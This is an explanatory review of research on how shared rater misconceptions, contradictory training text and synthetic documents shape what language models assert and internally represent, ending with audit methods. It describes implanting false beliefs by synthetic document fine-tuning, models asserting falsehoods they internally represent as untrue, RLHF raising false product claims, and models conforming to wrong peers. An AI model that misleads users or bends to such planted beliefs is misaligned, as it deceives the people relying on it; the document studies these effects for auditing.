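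To discourage copying, the researchers added a confidence loss, an extra training term that reinforces the student's own predictions even where they contradict the labels. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median fraction of the gap recovered on the language tasks from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8.

In an appendix, Burns and colleagues varied the type of error while keeping the supervisor's accuracy the same. They first trained simple classifiers on a language model's internal representation of science questions. When they created the errors by flipping labels at random, the students became much more accurate than the labels. When the supervisor used a subset of the information available to the student, so that the student could reproduce all of the supervisor's decisions, the student improved very little.

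They then combined the two by randomly flipping some of the labels from a supervisor that the student could reproduce. The student was about as accurate as the supervisor had been before the flips, so it had filtered out the random errors and kept the predictable ones. If this carries over to people, a model trained on raters who believe the tongue map and occasionally misclick would learn the map and ignore the misclicks.

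Fine-tuning whole models gave a similar contrast. When the errors fell on the longest questions, an easy pattern to learn, students learned the errors quickly. When the errors were random, students often kept improving throughout training. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) raises the same issue for contradictory training text. Models tend to favor correct answers over random errors, but may not when the errors are internally consistent.

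In the most extreme test, Burns and colleagues made copying trivial by adding the supervisor's label to every question, in a sentence that also asked for the model's opinion. The table shows the average share of the gap that students recovered.

| | Original tasks | Supervisor's label in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | about 0.2 | 0.002 |
| With the confidence loss | about 0.8 | 0.046 |

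The last figure has a margin of ±0.108, so the average benefit could be zero, although the confidence loss did help on several tasks.

These scores can be converted into errors avoided on 1,000 new claims, on which raters would again make 30 errors. If the ceiling is 100% and the student makes no errors of its own, a student that recovers 0.2 of the gap avoids six of the 30 errors, one that recovers 0.8 avoids 24, and one that recovers 0.002 repeats essentially all of them.

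Human misconceptions probably fall between the original tasks and the test with the label in the prompt. Prompts don't normally include the rater's opinion, so a model would have to predict it. But a language model has far more information for predicting people than Burns and colleagues' students had for predicting a small model. Many people have written about the tongue map, for example, while nobody writes articles about a particular small model's mistakes. Burns and colleagues warn that future models may be much better at imitating humans than their students were at imitating supervisors, and that this could make the results worse.

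They also mention that their own task was easier in one way. The students had been trained on human writing about the kinds of question they were answering, so the right answers may have been easy to draw out. This advantage would also apply to the tongue map, but not to a falsehood that nobody has corrected in writing.

### Later tests of unreliable supervision

Burns and colleagues trained their students on labels and did not run the later stage in which a policy learns from comparisons. Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025) included that stage in *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision*. They first trained a model to imitate example answers, then applied direct preference optimization to comparisons between its own answers. In most of the experiments, small language models supplied the flawed examples and comparisons; in one, people working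 under time limits did. Ye and colleagues describe the resulting errors as systematic because they tend to come from faulty reasoning or social bias rather than chance.

Imitation worked fairly well. The larger models outperformed the small models that had written their examples on mathematics, database code and safe instruction-following, but did much worse than when they learned from correct examples. The comparison stage added little or nothing, and sometimes made the model worse. When the researchers used a judge that always picked the better answer to the mathematics problems, the comparison stage improved the model, even if the model had first learned from flawed examples.

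Ye and colleagues' explanation is that, with unreliable comparisons, training couldn't safely move the model far enough to correct the mistakes it had picked up from the examples. A model that moved far from its starting point learned to satisfy the judge's errors, so only a small optimisation strength β was safe.

They propose using the comparisons to edit the examples instead. A judge compares an original example with a version written by the model, and the developer replaces the original if the judge prefers the new version, then retrains the model on the edited set. This outperformed preference optimization both with small-model supervisors and with the time-limited people. It works because the model's answers are often better than the examples and the judge can often tell. On the tongue question, judges who believe the map would keep an example that asserts F and replace one that asserts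 T. Unlike the errors of people in a hurry, theirs wouldn't go away with extra time alone.

*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) also cites Wang, Yue and Chen's *Critique Fine-Tuning* (2025) as evidence that training on people's mistakes can leave a model worse than it was before. However, *Critique Fine-Tuning* mainly compares training models to imitate answers in mathematics with training them to critique noisy answers, using critiques written by GPT-4o. Critique training scored 4–10% higher on six tests. So flawed answers can be useful for training if a competent critic identifies the flaws, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of raters who share a mistake, such as belief in the tongue map, which would lead a critic to mark T as the flawed answer.

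Canavan and colleagues tested methods that avoid human labels on difficult questions. Some look for consistent patterns in a model's own judgements. Others train the model on easy questions with reliable labels, in the hope that the training carries over to hard ones. Neither approach feeds raters' misconceptions into training, so both resemble the case in which the developer has removed the 30 errors and the two rules are tied.

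In one test, the methods had to choose between a correct and an incorrect solution to a mathematics problem. The researchers added a line to each prompt saying that a professor had given a particular answer, which matched one of the two solutions at random. Accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points for most methods. Adding exclamation marks and other punctuation to one solution changed accuracy by less than 5 points for most methods, and changing its tense made a difference of less than 2 points. Canavan and colleagues suggest that the model represented the professor's opinion more prominently. The model can't simply have lacked the mathematical knowledge, because the same methods did better on the same problems without the added line.

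In another test, the methods judged whether political statements were accurate. All but one, including a classifier trained only on correctly labelled comparisons of numbers, gave answers that matched the statements' political leaning more closely than their accuracy. The exception averaged many small classifiers of the model's internal activity. The result may be partly because the model, with only 8 billion parameters, did not know whether many of the statements were true.

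Canavan and colleagues also tried combining the two approaches and averaging several classifiers. Both helped in some tests, but no method was reliable in all of them. They warn that developers could easily miss such failures, because these methods are most useful when nobody has correct answers to check against.

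## Whether the falsehood replaces what the model knew

A model that asserts the tongue map may still represent the correct physiology in its weights. If so, a better prompt or a little more training might bring back the right answer. If training has overwritten the physiology, the developer would have to teach it to the model again.

A crowd's claim can reach a model in three ways. Raters can prefer answers that assert it, the model can train on documents that assert it, or someone can put the crowd's opinion in the prompt. Only the first is human feedback, but most experiments on false beliefs in language models use the other two, so much of the evidence about ratings is indirect.

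### Preference ratings

A direct test would start with facts that a model demonstrably knows, train it on unanimous preferences for false answers about them, and check whether the model still knows the facts. Each of the closest experiments lacks part of this design.

*Knowledge Editing in Language Models via Adapted Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) comes closest in method. The model generates its current answer to a question, and training treats that answer as rejected and a new fact as preferred. This repeats in cycles, each making the model's current answer less likely. On the tongue question, this would be like unanimous raters repeatedly choosing F over T. But knowledge editing aims to change the model's answer, and a changed answer doesn't show what happened to the old knowledge. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) reports that preference training can make a model choose a false claim in 97%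 of multiple-choice questions, but the claims included some about invented entities, which the model had no prior knowledge of.

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, studied what a model says and what it represents after RLHF for user satisfaction. In their simulated shop, a customer wants a particular feature, and the assistant has private information about whether the cheapest product has it. When that information showed that the feature was missing, Llama-3-8b claimed the product had it 11.8% of the time before RLHF and 67.9% afterwards. When the information didn't cover the feature, the rate rose from 20.9% to 84.5%. By the earlier odds formula, training multiplied the odds of a false claim by about 16 in the first case.

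The researchers also asked the model a separate multiple-choice question about the feature and recorded the probability it gave each option. After RLHF, the model often claimed features to which it gave a low probability. Liang and colleagues conclude that it had become "uncommitted to reporting" the truth more than confused about it. This fits the idea that training on preferences changes a model's answers but not its knowledge. However, the relevant facts were in the prompt, where training couldn't erase them, and the training rewarded good news rather than a belief that raters shared.

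Yamamoto and Kawahara (2026), in *Style-Debiased DPO*, make the same argument about facts stored in the weights. They first trained a model on text about new facts, after which about two-thirds of its answers in the preference data were correct. They then applied direct preference optimization, always with the correct answer as the preferred one. The standard method didn't improve accuracy, because it also made the model's own correct answers less likely when they differed from the preferred answer only in style. A version that avoided this did improve accuracy. Since both versions used the same correct answers, Yamamoto and Kawahara attribute the gain to better access to stored knowledge, not to new knowledge.

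Yamamoto and Kawahara also point out that the policy's KL divergence from its starting point can't exceed the reward it gains divided by the weight on the KL penalty, which limits how far preference training can move a model. Under a further assumption, this also limits how much stored knowledge can change. The limit gives less protection when every rater believes the falsehood, because the reward gap then has no natural upper bound. They warn that training far past the optimum endangers stored knowledge.

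There is similar evidence from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In *Honesty Is a Race* (2026), some models ended up giving the same verdict every time. A probe (a small classifier that predicts a property such as truth from a model's internal activations) still found signs of knowledge that their answers no longer showed.

Raters who believe the tongue map would probably change what a policy says about taste well before they changed what it represents internally. This is a guess from similar cases, and it assumes that the base model had learned the physiology correctly.

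### Contradictory training text

A base model's training text contradicts itself about the tongue map. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Konstantin Krestnikov tested what models learn from such contradictions. He trained small models from scratch on 5,000 mathematics problems, each appearing once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. In one version, the wrong solutions contained random errors. In the other, every wrong solution to a given type of problem followed the same false rule.

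Comparing the right answer with a single wrong one would give a misleading result. If errors on a problem can take 12 forms, a model that merely copies the frequencies in its training text gives 50% of the probability to the right answer and about 4% to each wrong one. The right answer then beats any particular wrong answer by 12 to 1, though the model has no preference for the truth. Krestnikov therefore added up all the wrong answers:

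share = P(right answer) / (P(right answer) + sum of P(each possible wrong answer)).

A model that copies frequencies scores exactly 50%, however many forms the errors can take.

| Parameters | Random errors | One false rule | One false rule, equal lengths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 18.6% | 43.5% | 46.7% |
| 12 million | 31.6% | 45.8% | 48.3% |
| 26 million | 44.1% | 46.4% | 48.1% |
| 86 million | 59.0% | 48.8% | 49.3% |

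Only the largest of these models favoured the right answer over random errors. The low figures for the smaller models partly reflect a lack of skill, since they spread probability over answers that never appeared in training. No model favoured the right answer over a consistent false rule. The figures in the third column lean slightly towards the false rule, largely because the false solutions were about half a token shorter on average and models give shorter strings more probability. With solutions of equal length, the figures come close to 50%.

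One false rule gave a different result. It added a fixed amount to the first multiplication in a solution and left the rest of the working correct. The right answer received 55.6% at 86 million parameters and 62.6% at 3.5 million, although the solutions were equally long. A consistent error therefore doesn't always do as well as the truth, and Krestnikov has no measured explanation for this exception. The main contrast still recurred in models with up to 3.08 billion parameters, where the right answer received 54–57% against random errors and 49–51% against a consistent rule.

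The model preferred false solutions more often when they made up a larger share of the solutions. It preferred the false solution in 72% of pairs when 60% of the solutions followed the false rule, and in 90% when 80% did.

The tongue map is a consistent error, because every diagram puts sweetness at the tip. If these results carry over, a base model wouldn't discount the map for being false, and how often it asserts the map would depend largely on how much text supports or rejects it. Real training text also includes accounts of taste receptors that conflict with the map without mentioning it, and Krestnikov's problems had no such indirect evidence. He makes no claims about commercial models.

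### Documents that all tell one story

A researcher who wants a model to believe a false claim can use synthetic document fine-tuning. A language model generates thousands of texts that treat the claim as true, and the target model trains on them. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) used this method to study how deeply models can come to believe false claims.

For each claim, the researchers described a world in which it was true, including background and consequences. A model then turned the description into 40,000 news articles, textbook passages, papers and other documents, and revised them. The researchers trained Llama 3.3 70B Instruct on these documents mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages, usually one claim at a time. They compared this with telling the model the claim in a persuasive prompt and with editing the model's weights directly.

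They used 24 claims in four classes:

| Class | Example of a false claim | What it conflicts with |
|---|---|---|
| After the model's knowledge cutoff | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Nothing in the training text |
| Before the cutoff | The golfer Dustin Johnson turned down a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Reports of a particular event |
| Subtle | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Technical knowledge, on inspection |
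| Egregious | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Basic science or history |

Slocum and colleagues call a belief deep if it passes three kinds of test. The first is generality, or whether the model uses the claim in tasks that don't mention it. After training on the false claim that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F, the model might have to write code for a smart oven or estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. The second is robustness. In one test, the researchers told the model that someone had just trained it on something false and told it to answer from common sense. In another, a second model argued against the claim for four turns. The third is whether the model's internal representation of the claim resembles that of a true statement.

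Editing the weights directly did poorly throughout. Prompting worked well, but the model often dropped the false claim when challenged. Models trained on synthetic documents used the false claims in indirect tasks and mostly stuck to them under challenge, sometimes trying to convince the opposing model. Longer reasoning made almost no difference. In a smaller experiment, the reasoning model Qwen3-32B switched sides midway through its reasoning in at most 10% of cases.

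The egregious claims were the exception. The model trained on inverse-cube gravity used that law to solve physics problems, but it could identify the law as false when the researchers showed it a text stating the law and asked what was wrong. This is probably because such a claim conflicts with much else the model has learned, such as facts about orbits, tides and the length of the year, from text that assumes an inverse square law. Even 40,000 documents can revise only some of those connections, so a different kind of question may draw on knowledge that training didn't change.

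Two other results support this explanation. The probability the model assigned to the false answer before training predicted how strongly it believed the claim afterward, explaining about 60% of the variation on most measures. Egregious claims also needed more varied evidence. Cutting the number of different documents from 40,000 to 2,000, while keeping the amount of training constant, lowered belief in one egregious claim from 80% to 50% but barely lowered belief in more plausible claims.

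Standard truth probes classified most of the implanted claims as true and the facts they replaced as false. A stricter test implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in a smaller model and trained probes specifically to tell them apart. These probes still identified most of the false claims, missing only those about events. That doesn't prove the model disbelieved them, because synthetic documents have quirks, such as frequent words for surprise, that could mark a claim as unusual rather than false.

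### Where the tongue map would fall

By these definitions the tongue map belongs in the subtle class, because it sounds plausible and seeing that it conflicts with other facts takes some knowledge of physiology or a careful experiment with sugar water. It may be easier to implant than the methane claim, because base models' training data already includes textbooks that assert it. A developer who trained a model on thousands of documents about the map should therefore expect the model to defend it and to use it in new contexts, perhaps when asked to design a tasting spoon.

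Two results from Slocum and colleagues suggest that ratings would implant a shallower belief than documents do. First, varying the documents did little for a model's answers to direct questions but greatly improved its use of the claim elsewhere. A hundred votes on one question about taste would be more like repeating a document than varying it, though raters who relied on the map across hundreds of questions about cooking, medicine and wine would come closer to the effect of varied documents. Second, training on conversations worked as well as training on documents when the model learned from both sides of the conversation, but less well when it learned only from the assistant's replies, as developers usually arrange it.

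### Warnings that a claim is false

Labelling a document as false can do surprisingly little to stop a model from believing it. Slocum and colleagues began every document with a line stating that it was synthetic and meant to make a model believe something false. This warning reduced belief in the egregious claims but barely changed belief in the others. The model could recognise the warning when asked about it directly, so the result was not due to the model missing it.

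In 2026 other researchers tested much stronger warnings on six invented claims, including that the singer Ed Sheeran won the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics. They surrounded each document with several sentences saying that the story was false. Training on these documents raised Qwen3.5-397B-A17B's rate of endorsing the claims from 2.5% to 88.6%, compared with 92.4% when the documents had no warnings. When the researchers put the same documents with warnings in the prompt instead, the model endorsed the claims only 15.3% of the time. The warnings therefore largely worked in the prompt but had little effect in training. The researchers called this negation neglect.

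The phrasing of the denial made a large difference. Adding the true version of events, such as the name of the real winner, reduced belief to 39.9%. Putting the denial inside the claim ("Ed Sheeran did not win") reduced it to 0% and 7% for the two claims tested.

An article that describes the four taste zones at length and then calls them a myth could therefore teach a model that the zones are real. An article saying that the tongue does not have separate taste zones should be safer. The effect must be weaker in some training, though, because models learn from ordinary text that Hogwarts is fictional. These experiments packed many documents about one claim into a short period of training, whereas ordinary training text also contains much separate discussion of what is true.

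### Asserting a claim without adopting it

Training can also make a model state a falsehood consistently while it still represents the truth. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) took 12 recent facts that Qwen3.6-27B knew and trained it on false versions of them, using two datasets. One came from instructions to assert the false version and never admit that it was false. The other described a world in which the false version was true, along with what followed from it. The researchers removed the instructions before training, so the model saw only the resulting text.

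Both datasets made the model assert the false version in answer to new questions, but the coherent story came closer to replacing the fact. A truth probe, used to compare how true the model represented each version as being, usually ranked the false version higher after training on the story. After training on the instructed assertions, the true version more often stayed higher.

Models that kept representing the truth gave more misaligned answers to unrelated questions, and the more strongly they represented it, the more such answers they gave. Among models trained on instructed assertions, the correlation was 0.96 on one set of test questions and 0.77 on another, with one fact as an exception. The coherent story produced less misalignment for 11 of the 12 facts. In a separate experiment that trained models on wrong answers to mathematics problems, the share of misaligned answers rose from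 4% to over 60% as the training answers became more obviously wrong.

A vote for F only marks F as the better answer, so in that respect it is more like an instruction to assert F than a description of a world in which F makes sense. If the similarity holds, raters who overrule a model that knows the physiology could do damage beyond the subject of taste. But Villegas-Suarez and colleagues trained directly on false answers, and preferences may work differently. Their measures also sometimes disagree. After training on wrong answers to whole sets of questions, the models' multiple-choice probabilities still favoured the truth, but the false answers became harder for the probe to distinguish from true ones.

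### False statements in the prompt

A prompt doesn't change a model's weights, so a falsehood in the prompt can't permanently overwrite what the model knew. The model may still treat the falsehood as true for the length of a conversation. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, looked for signs of this in Qwen3-8B. They used a Jacobian lens, which translates a model's internal activity partway through its calculations into the words it is disposed to produce. Words such as "false" and "wrong" appeared more strongly when the prompt contained a false fact than when it contained no fact. In Slocum and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, standard probes classified falsehoods from a prompt as true. The two teams used different models and tools, and it isn't clear which result is more reliable.

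Sutradhar and Roger then trained the model to accept whatever fact appeared between special tags in its prompt. They used synthetic documents about thousands of false facts, with each document preceded by the fact it assumed, and tested the model on facts it had never seen. They counted a response as showing belief only if it acted on the fact and didn't mention the prompt as the source. The rate rose from 9% in the original model to 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after 10,000. Most of the original model's other responses failed the test because they said where the fact came from, so the low rate doesn't mean that the model rejected the fact in the other 91%.

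After this training, the lens no longer showed the words for falsehood when the model read a false fact in the tags. But the belief was weaker than one implanted by documents about that particular fact, and the model gave it up more often when a user pushed back. A model can therefore learn to accept claims from a particular source in general, including claims that appeared in none of the training documents. Ratings that consistently rewarded a model for deferring to what people say could have a similar effect, though the experiment used documents rather than ratings.

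### A unanimous crowd in the prompt

In the 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch asked people to compare the lengths of lines after several actors had all given the same wrong answer. People went along with the actors about 32% of the time, but only 5.5% of the time if one other person gave the right answer, according to figures cited in *LLMs Trust Their Own* (Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani, 2026).

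Soffer and colleagues gave 12 open models a similar test. Each model saw seven peers unanimously give a wrong answer before it answered questions from nine sets, including a written version of Asch's line test. On average, the models switched from their own answer to the group's 13.3% of the time, or 6.7% if they reasoned step by step first. These rates are well below Asch's, but the comparison is loose because the models answered different questions and, unlike Asch's subjects, did not risk embarrassment in front of a group. One small model, Llama-3.2-3B, switched 40.8% of the time, and no other model exceeded 16.9%.

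Conformity also depended on the peers' group. It fell from 13.3% to 4.2% when the researchers assigned the model to a blue group and the wrong peers to a green one, and rose to 16.4% when the peers were also blue. The colours gave no information about who was likely to be right or whether the peers had reached their answers independently, so the models weren't weighing the peers' agreement as Bayes' rule requires. Labelling the peers as human made no significant difference compared with no labels. An ally who gave the right answer didn't help much either. Conformity stayed about the same when the ally belonged to the same group as the wrong majority, and rose to 21.4% when the majority belonged to the model's group and the ally to the other.

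A model is sometimes right to follow a group. If its information about Croatia's currency is out of date, for example, it should defer to 100 residents. Qu, Fu and Hu (2026), in *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, therefore tested whether peers could correct a model as well as mislead it. Four small open models each answered 2,500 questions alone, then saw the answers of six simulated peers and answered again. In one condition, all six peers gave the right answer. In another, all six gave the same wrong answer. In the mixed condition, three gave the right answer and the other three each gave a different wrong one.

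| Model | Right answers abandoned, mixed peers | Right answers abandoned, all peers wrong | Wrong answers corrected, mixed peers | Wrong answers corrected, all peers right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.1% | 95.5% | 55.6% | 98.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 51.7% | 61.3% | 24.4% | 39.9% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 10.5% | 18.4% | 3.2% | 5.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.8% | 79.6% | 44.0% | 59.0% |
| All four | 15.6% | 62.9% | 32.7% | 51.5% |

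Qu and colleagues conclude that models are much easier to mislead than to correct. Compared with a mixed condition, unanimous wrong peers raised the rate of changes from right to wrong answers by 47 percentage points, while unanimous right peers raised the rate of changes from wrong to right by only 19. The mixed condition exaggerates this difference because its right answer has three votes and each wrong answer has one, which already discourages bad changes and encourages good ones. The gap is smaller when only the unanimous conditions are compared: models followed wrong peers 62.9% of the time and right peers 51.5%. Qwen2.5-7B followed right peers slightly more often than wrong ones. Qu and colleagues also note that the questions a model first gets wrong are probably harder. The other three models may still be easier to mislead than to correct, but the size of the difference is uncertain.

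Step-by-step reasoning also reduced the harm from peers who all gave the same wrong answer in this experiment. Asking models to reflect before finalising an answer made them less likely to change it, whether or not the change would have helped.

Peers can do more damage when they supply supporting details. Xu, An and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents "Misremember" Collectively*, tested 13 models on 4,838 multiple-choice questions. In one condition, ordinary peers argued for a plausible wrong answer. In another, five peers played different roles, including an expert, someone who supplied invented details, and a doubter who was eventually persuaded. The researchers measured the share of answers that a model got right alone but wrong after the discussion. With ordinary peers, it was 15% for Claude 4 Sonnet, 27% for GPT-5 and 67% for Qwen3-235B. With the five roles, it was 35%, 31% and 69%.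 The first two models date from 2025, and neither is among the strongest systems now.

Xu and colleagues also tested whether the error lasted by summarising the discussion and giving the summary to the model in a new conversation. With ordinary peers, GPT-5's share fell to 3%, while Qwen3-235B's fell only to 48%. The paper calls such errors long-term beliefs, but the model's weights never changed, and the falsehood survived only in the summary. The corresponding figures for the five-part discussion are inconsistent. They put GPT-5's error rate at 39%, but its original errors and the answers it reportedly switched total at most 19%.

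### Repeating the majority's answer while representing another

A model that changes its answer to match its peers may not have changed what it represents internally. Ni and Zou (2026) tested this in *Silent Dissent* with questions that need an unstated intermediate step. For example, to name the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia stands, a model must get from the building to Spain and from Spain to Madrid. Three scripted peers all gave a wrong answer, such as Rome. Nobody in the conversation mentioned Spain, so if Spain appeared in the model's internal activity when it answered "Rome", the model must have worked it out.

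Ni and Zou first tried to read the model's preferred answer directly. They told a model to report a given multiple-choice letter regardless of what it thought, and their readout ranked the model's own letter first in none of 1,000 cases. They then looked for the intermediate step instead, using a Jacobian lens. Their score is the rate at which that step appeared among the lens's top 100 words, minus the rate for an unrelated step, so 0 means no trace of it. The second column of the table shows how often the model gave in, and the rest of the table covers only those cases.

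| Model | Gave in to three peers | Score with its earlier answer visible | Score with its earlier answer hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 8% | 0.85 | 0.43 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 39% | 0.22 | 0.29 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 25% | 0.24 | 0.37 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90% | 0.03 | 0.25 |

The scores in the last column matter most because a model that could see its earlier answer, "Madrid", might have worked back from it to Spain. With that answer hidden, all four models still represented the original step to some degree while stating the majority's answer. Hiding it also raised the rate at which Qwen3.5-4B adopted the majority's answer from 8% to 89%, so the model's apparent independence had depended largely on seeing its earlier answer.

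These models also represented the step behind their peers' answer, such as Italy. Ni and Zou call what they found a represented premise rather than a belief, since reading "Sagrada Familia" may automatically activate a representation of Spain, regardless of what the model then does with it. Similarly, a policy that asserts the tongue map might still represent the fact that taste buds cover the tongue, without that fact affecting its answer.

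To see whether the premise could affect the answer, Ni and Zou strengthened it in the models' internal activity. This brought back the original answer in the two Qwen models but not in Gemma, even though the premise was about as easy to read from Gemma's activity.

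## Testing a trained model for its raters' errors

To find out whether mistaken ratings have changed a model, a developer needs questions whose answers don't come from the raters. The basic audit compares the model before and after tuning, both on claims the raters tend to get wrong and on claims they get right. This can only find errors that somebody outside the rater pool has already noticed. To find other errors, researchers have tried to determine what is true from the model itself, with mixed results.

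### Choosing the claims

The developer starts with claims that measurements or records can settle, such as the location of taste receptors. The developer then surveys people from the rater pool, ideally ones who supplied no ratings, to find which of these claims most raters get wrong. A general list of popular misconceptions can't replace the survey, because a pool with many nurses, for example, may reject the misconceptions about health but share those about history. TruthfulQA can supply candidate claims, but its answers have been public since 2021, so a model may have memorised them.

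To help identify the cause of any errors, testers can also record what share of raters believe each claim and whether the claim came up in the ratings. If the ratings caused the errors, the model's answers should usually shift more on claims that 95% of raters believe than on claims that 55% believe. New errors on claims that nobody rated would suggest that the model has learned to predict what raters believe, like the human simulator.

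The audit also needs control claims, on which most raters are right. These controls should match the misconceptions in subject, difficulty and how often the base model gets them wrong. Without them, a developer can't tell whether the model learned the raters' errors or became less accurate in general. The developer should choose the misconceptions and the controls in the same way. If the misconceptions are ones that the base model answered correctly on a first try, some of those answers were lucky, and errors will appear to rise on a second try even without any training.

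Screening the training data for harmful content is not a substitute for testing the trained model. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues ran two content filters over their false-fact datasets, and neither flagged more than 2.2% of any dataset. The same filters flagged 76–99% of datasets containing openly harmful medical and financial advice.

### Scoring the three models

A base model doesn't reliably answer questions, so the developer compares the probabilities it assigns to the false claim F and the true claim T as continuations of the same text, using several wordings of similar length. For the reward model, the developer scores matched pairs of answers and calculates r(F) − r(T). For the policy, the developer collects free-form answers and counts how many assert F. Whoever grades those answers needs the answer key, since a human or AI grader may share the misconception. If the model was trained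 to imitate good answers before it was trained on ratings, the developer also needs to test that intermediate version, because the example answers may have introduced the error.

Multiple-choice questions alone can miss errors that a model learned in training. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues trained models on wrong answers. Those models would have passed a multiple-choice test, even though they gave wrong answers when they answered new questions in their own words.

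Testers should also give the policy tasks that depend on the claim without mentioning it, like those in the belief-depth tests. For example, they could ask whether someone who has lost all taste at the tip of the tongue can still taste sugar. The tongue map implies that they can't, but they can. A model trained on many articles debunking the map might say the map is false when asked about it and still get this question wrong.

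### A worked example with 200 claims

Suppose a developer tests 200 misconceptions and takes one answer per claim from each model. The base model gives 20 false answers (10%) and the policy gives 36 (18%), a rise of 8 percentage points. If the two models had answered separate sets of claims, the standard error of that rise would be

√(0.10 × 0.90/200 + 0.18 × 0.82/200) ≈ 0.034,

or 3.4 points. The 95% confidence interval would run from 1.2 to 14.8 points, so the true rise could be trivial or very large.

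But both models answered the same claims, so the developer can pair the results:

| | Policy correct | Policy false | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model correct | 160 | 20 | 180 |
| Base model false | 4 | 16 | 20 |
| Total | 164 | 36 | 200 |

Only the 24 claims on which the models differ carry information about the change. With b newly false answers, c newly correct ones and n claims, the standard error is

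√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n = √(24 − 1.28) / 200 ≈ 0.024.

The interval narrows to between 3.3 and 12.7 points. To get the same precision without pairing, the developer would need about 420 claims for each model.

This calculation assumes that the claims shift independently, but claims taken from the same school textbook might well shift together. If the 200 claims formed 40 such groups of five, with a correlation of 0.5 between the shifts within a group, the standard error would rise to 4.1 points and the interval would just include zero. Testing 200 separate misconceptions is therefore better than testing five versions each of 40.

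Now suppose false answers on 200 control claims fall from 20 to 18, with six newly false and eight newly correct. Errors fell by 1 percentage point on the controls and rose by 8 on the misconceptions, a difference of 9 points with a standard error of 3.0. This is good evidence that training had an effect specific to the claims that raters get wrong. If errors had also risen by 8 points on the controls, training would more likely have made the model less accurate in general.

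### Reading the results

The scores from the three models help to locate the source of an error:

| Base model favours | Reward model favours | Policy asserts | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | F | F | Training on the ratings introduced the error |
| T | F | T | The ratings favour the error, but training was too weak to bring it out |
| F | F | F | The model learned the error from text, and the ratings reinforced it |
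| F | T | F | The ratings favour the truth, but training was too weak to bring it out |
| T | T | F | Another cause, such as bad example answers or a few false answers with very high scores |

Anyone who tests only the policy could mistake the second row for a clean result. The error could still appear if the developer trained for longer or used the same reward model for best-of-N sampling.

Indirect tasks also help show how far the error has spread. If a policy asserts the tongue map when asked directly but says that the person with the damaged tongue can taste sugar, training has probably changed little besides its stock answer. If it gets both wrong, the error has spread further, and correcting the answer to one question probably won't remove it.

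### When nobody has the answers

All of this testing requires an answer key. If the raters, the developer and the experts they consult share a false belief, they will put it among the control claims and count the model's accurate answers as errors. The model may be the only available source of the right answer, but it may have learned to give the answers that people would judge true, as Friedl, Ward and colleagues observe in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026).

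**Contrast-consistent search** looks for truth in a model's internal activity without using any labels. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, introduced it for yes-or-no questions. It works as follows:

1. Write each question twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No".
2. Run both versions through the model and record its internal activations.
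3. Subtract the average "Yes" activation from the "Yes" versions and the average "No" activation from the "No" versions, so that the final word itself no longer separates them.
4. Train a probe that turns each activation into a probability that the statement is true. Call these probabilities p(yes) and p(no).

The probe learns by minimising

[p(yes) − (1 − p(no))]² + [the smaller of p(yes) and p(no)]².

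The first term penalizes the probe when the two probabilities don't add up to 1. The second stops the probe from giving 0.5 for everything. A probe that gives 0.9 and 0.2 has a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while one that gives 0.5 and 0.5 has a loss of 0.25.

Across five models and ten datasets, the method was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers, corrected for bias towards one label, and 83.7% for a probe trained on correct labels. Swapping the two probabilities leaves the method's loss unchanged, so the loss can't determine which end of the method's own probe scale means "true". The researchers reported whichever reading was more accurate, which requires an answer key. They also describe a way to identify the right reading in principle, by testing combined statements.

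**Internal coherence maximisation** works on labels instead of activations. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, search for the set of true/false labels that a pretrained model finds most coherent. To score a set, they hide each label in turn, ask how probable the model finds it given all the others, and add up the logarithms of these probabilities. They call this sum mutual predictability. The full score is

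α × mutual predictability − number of contradictions,

where α sets the balance between the two. Two different answers to one sum can't both be true, for example, so labelling both "true" counts as a contradiction. Without this term, the search could score well by giving every claim the same label.

The search begins by giving about eight claims random labels. It then picks another claim, gives it the label that is most probable under the model, and repairs any contradictions this creates. It keeps the change if the score rises. It sometimes keeps a change that lowers the score, mostly early on, to avoid getting stuck. It can also return to claims it has already labelled and correct early mistakes.

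On TruthfulQA, a model trained on these labels was right 90.9% of the time, compared with 92.0% for training on the correct labels and 63.0% for contrast-consistent search. This result is encouraging because the test consists of the kind of misconception that raters share. But people have debunked those misconceptions in writing, and the researchers couldn't check whether the training text of the Llama models they used contained the test. The method also fails on ideas that aren't prominent in the model. When the researchers defined a good poem as one that mentions the sun, the method did no better than guessing.

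### Why consistency doesn't single out the truth

Both methods assume that true answers are consistent with one another in a way that few other sets of answers are, but people's beliefs can be consistent in the same way. Someone who believes the tongue map says yes to "Does the tongue have separate taste zones?" and no to its negation. A probe for people's beliefs would give p(yes) = 1 and p(no) = 0, and a probe for the truth would give 0 and 1, so both would have a loss of zero.

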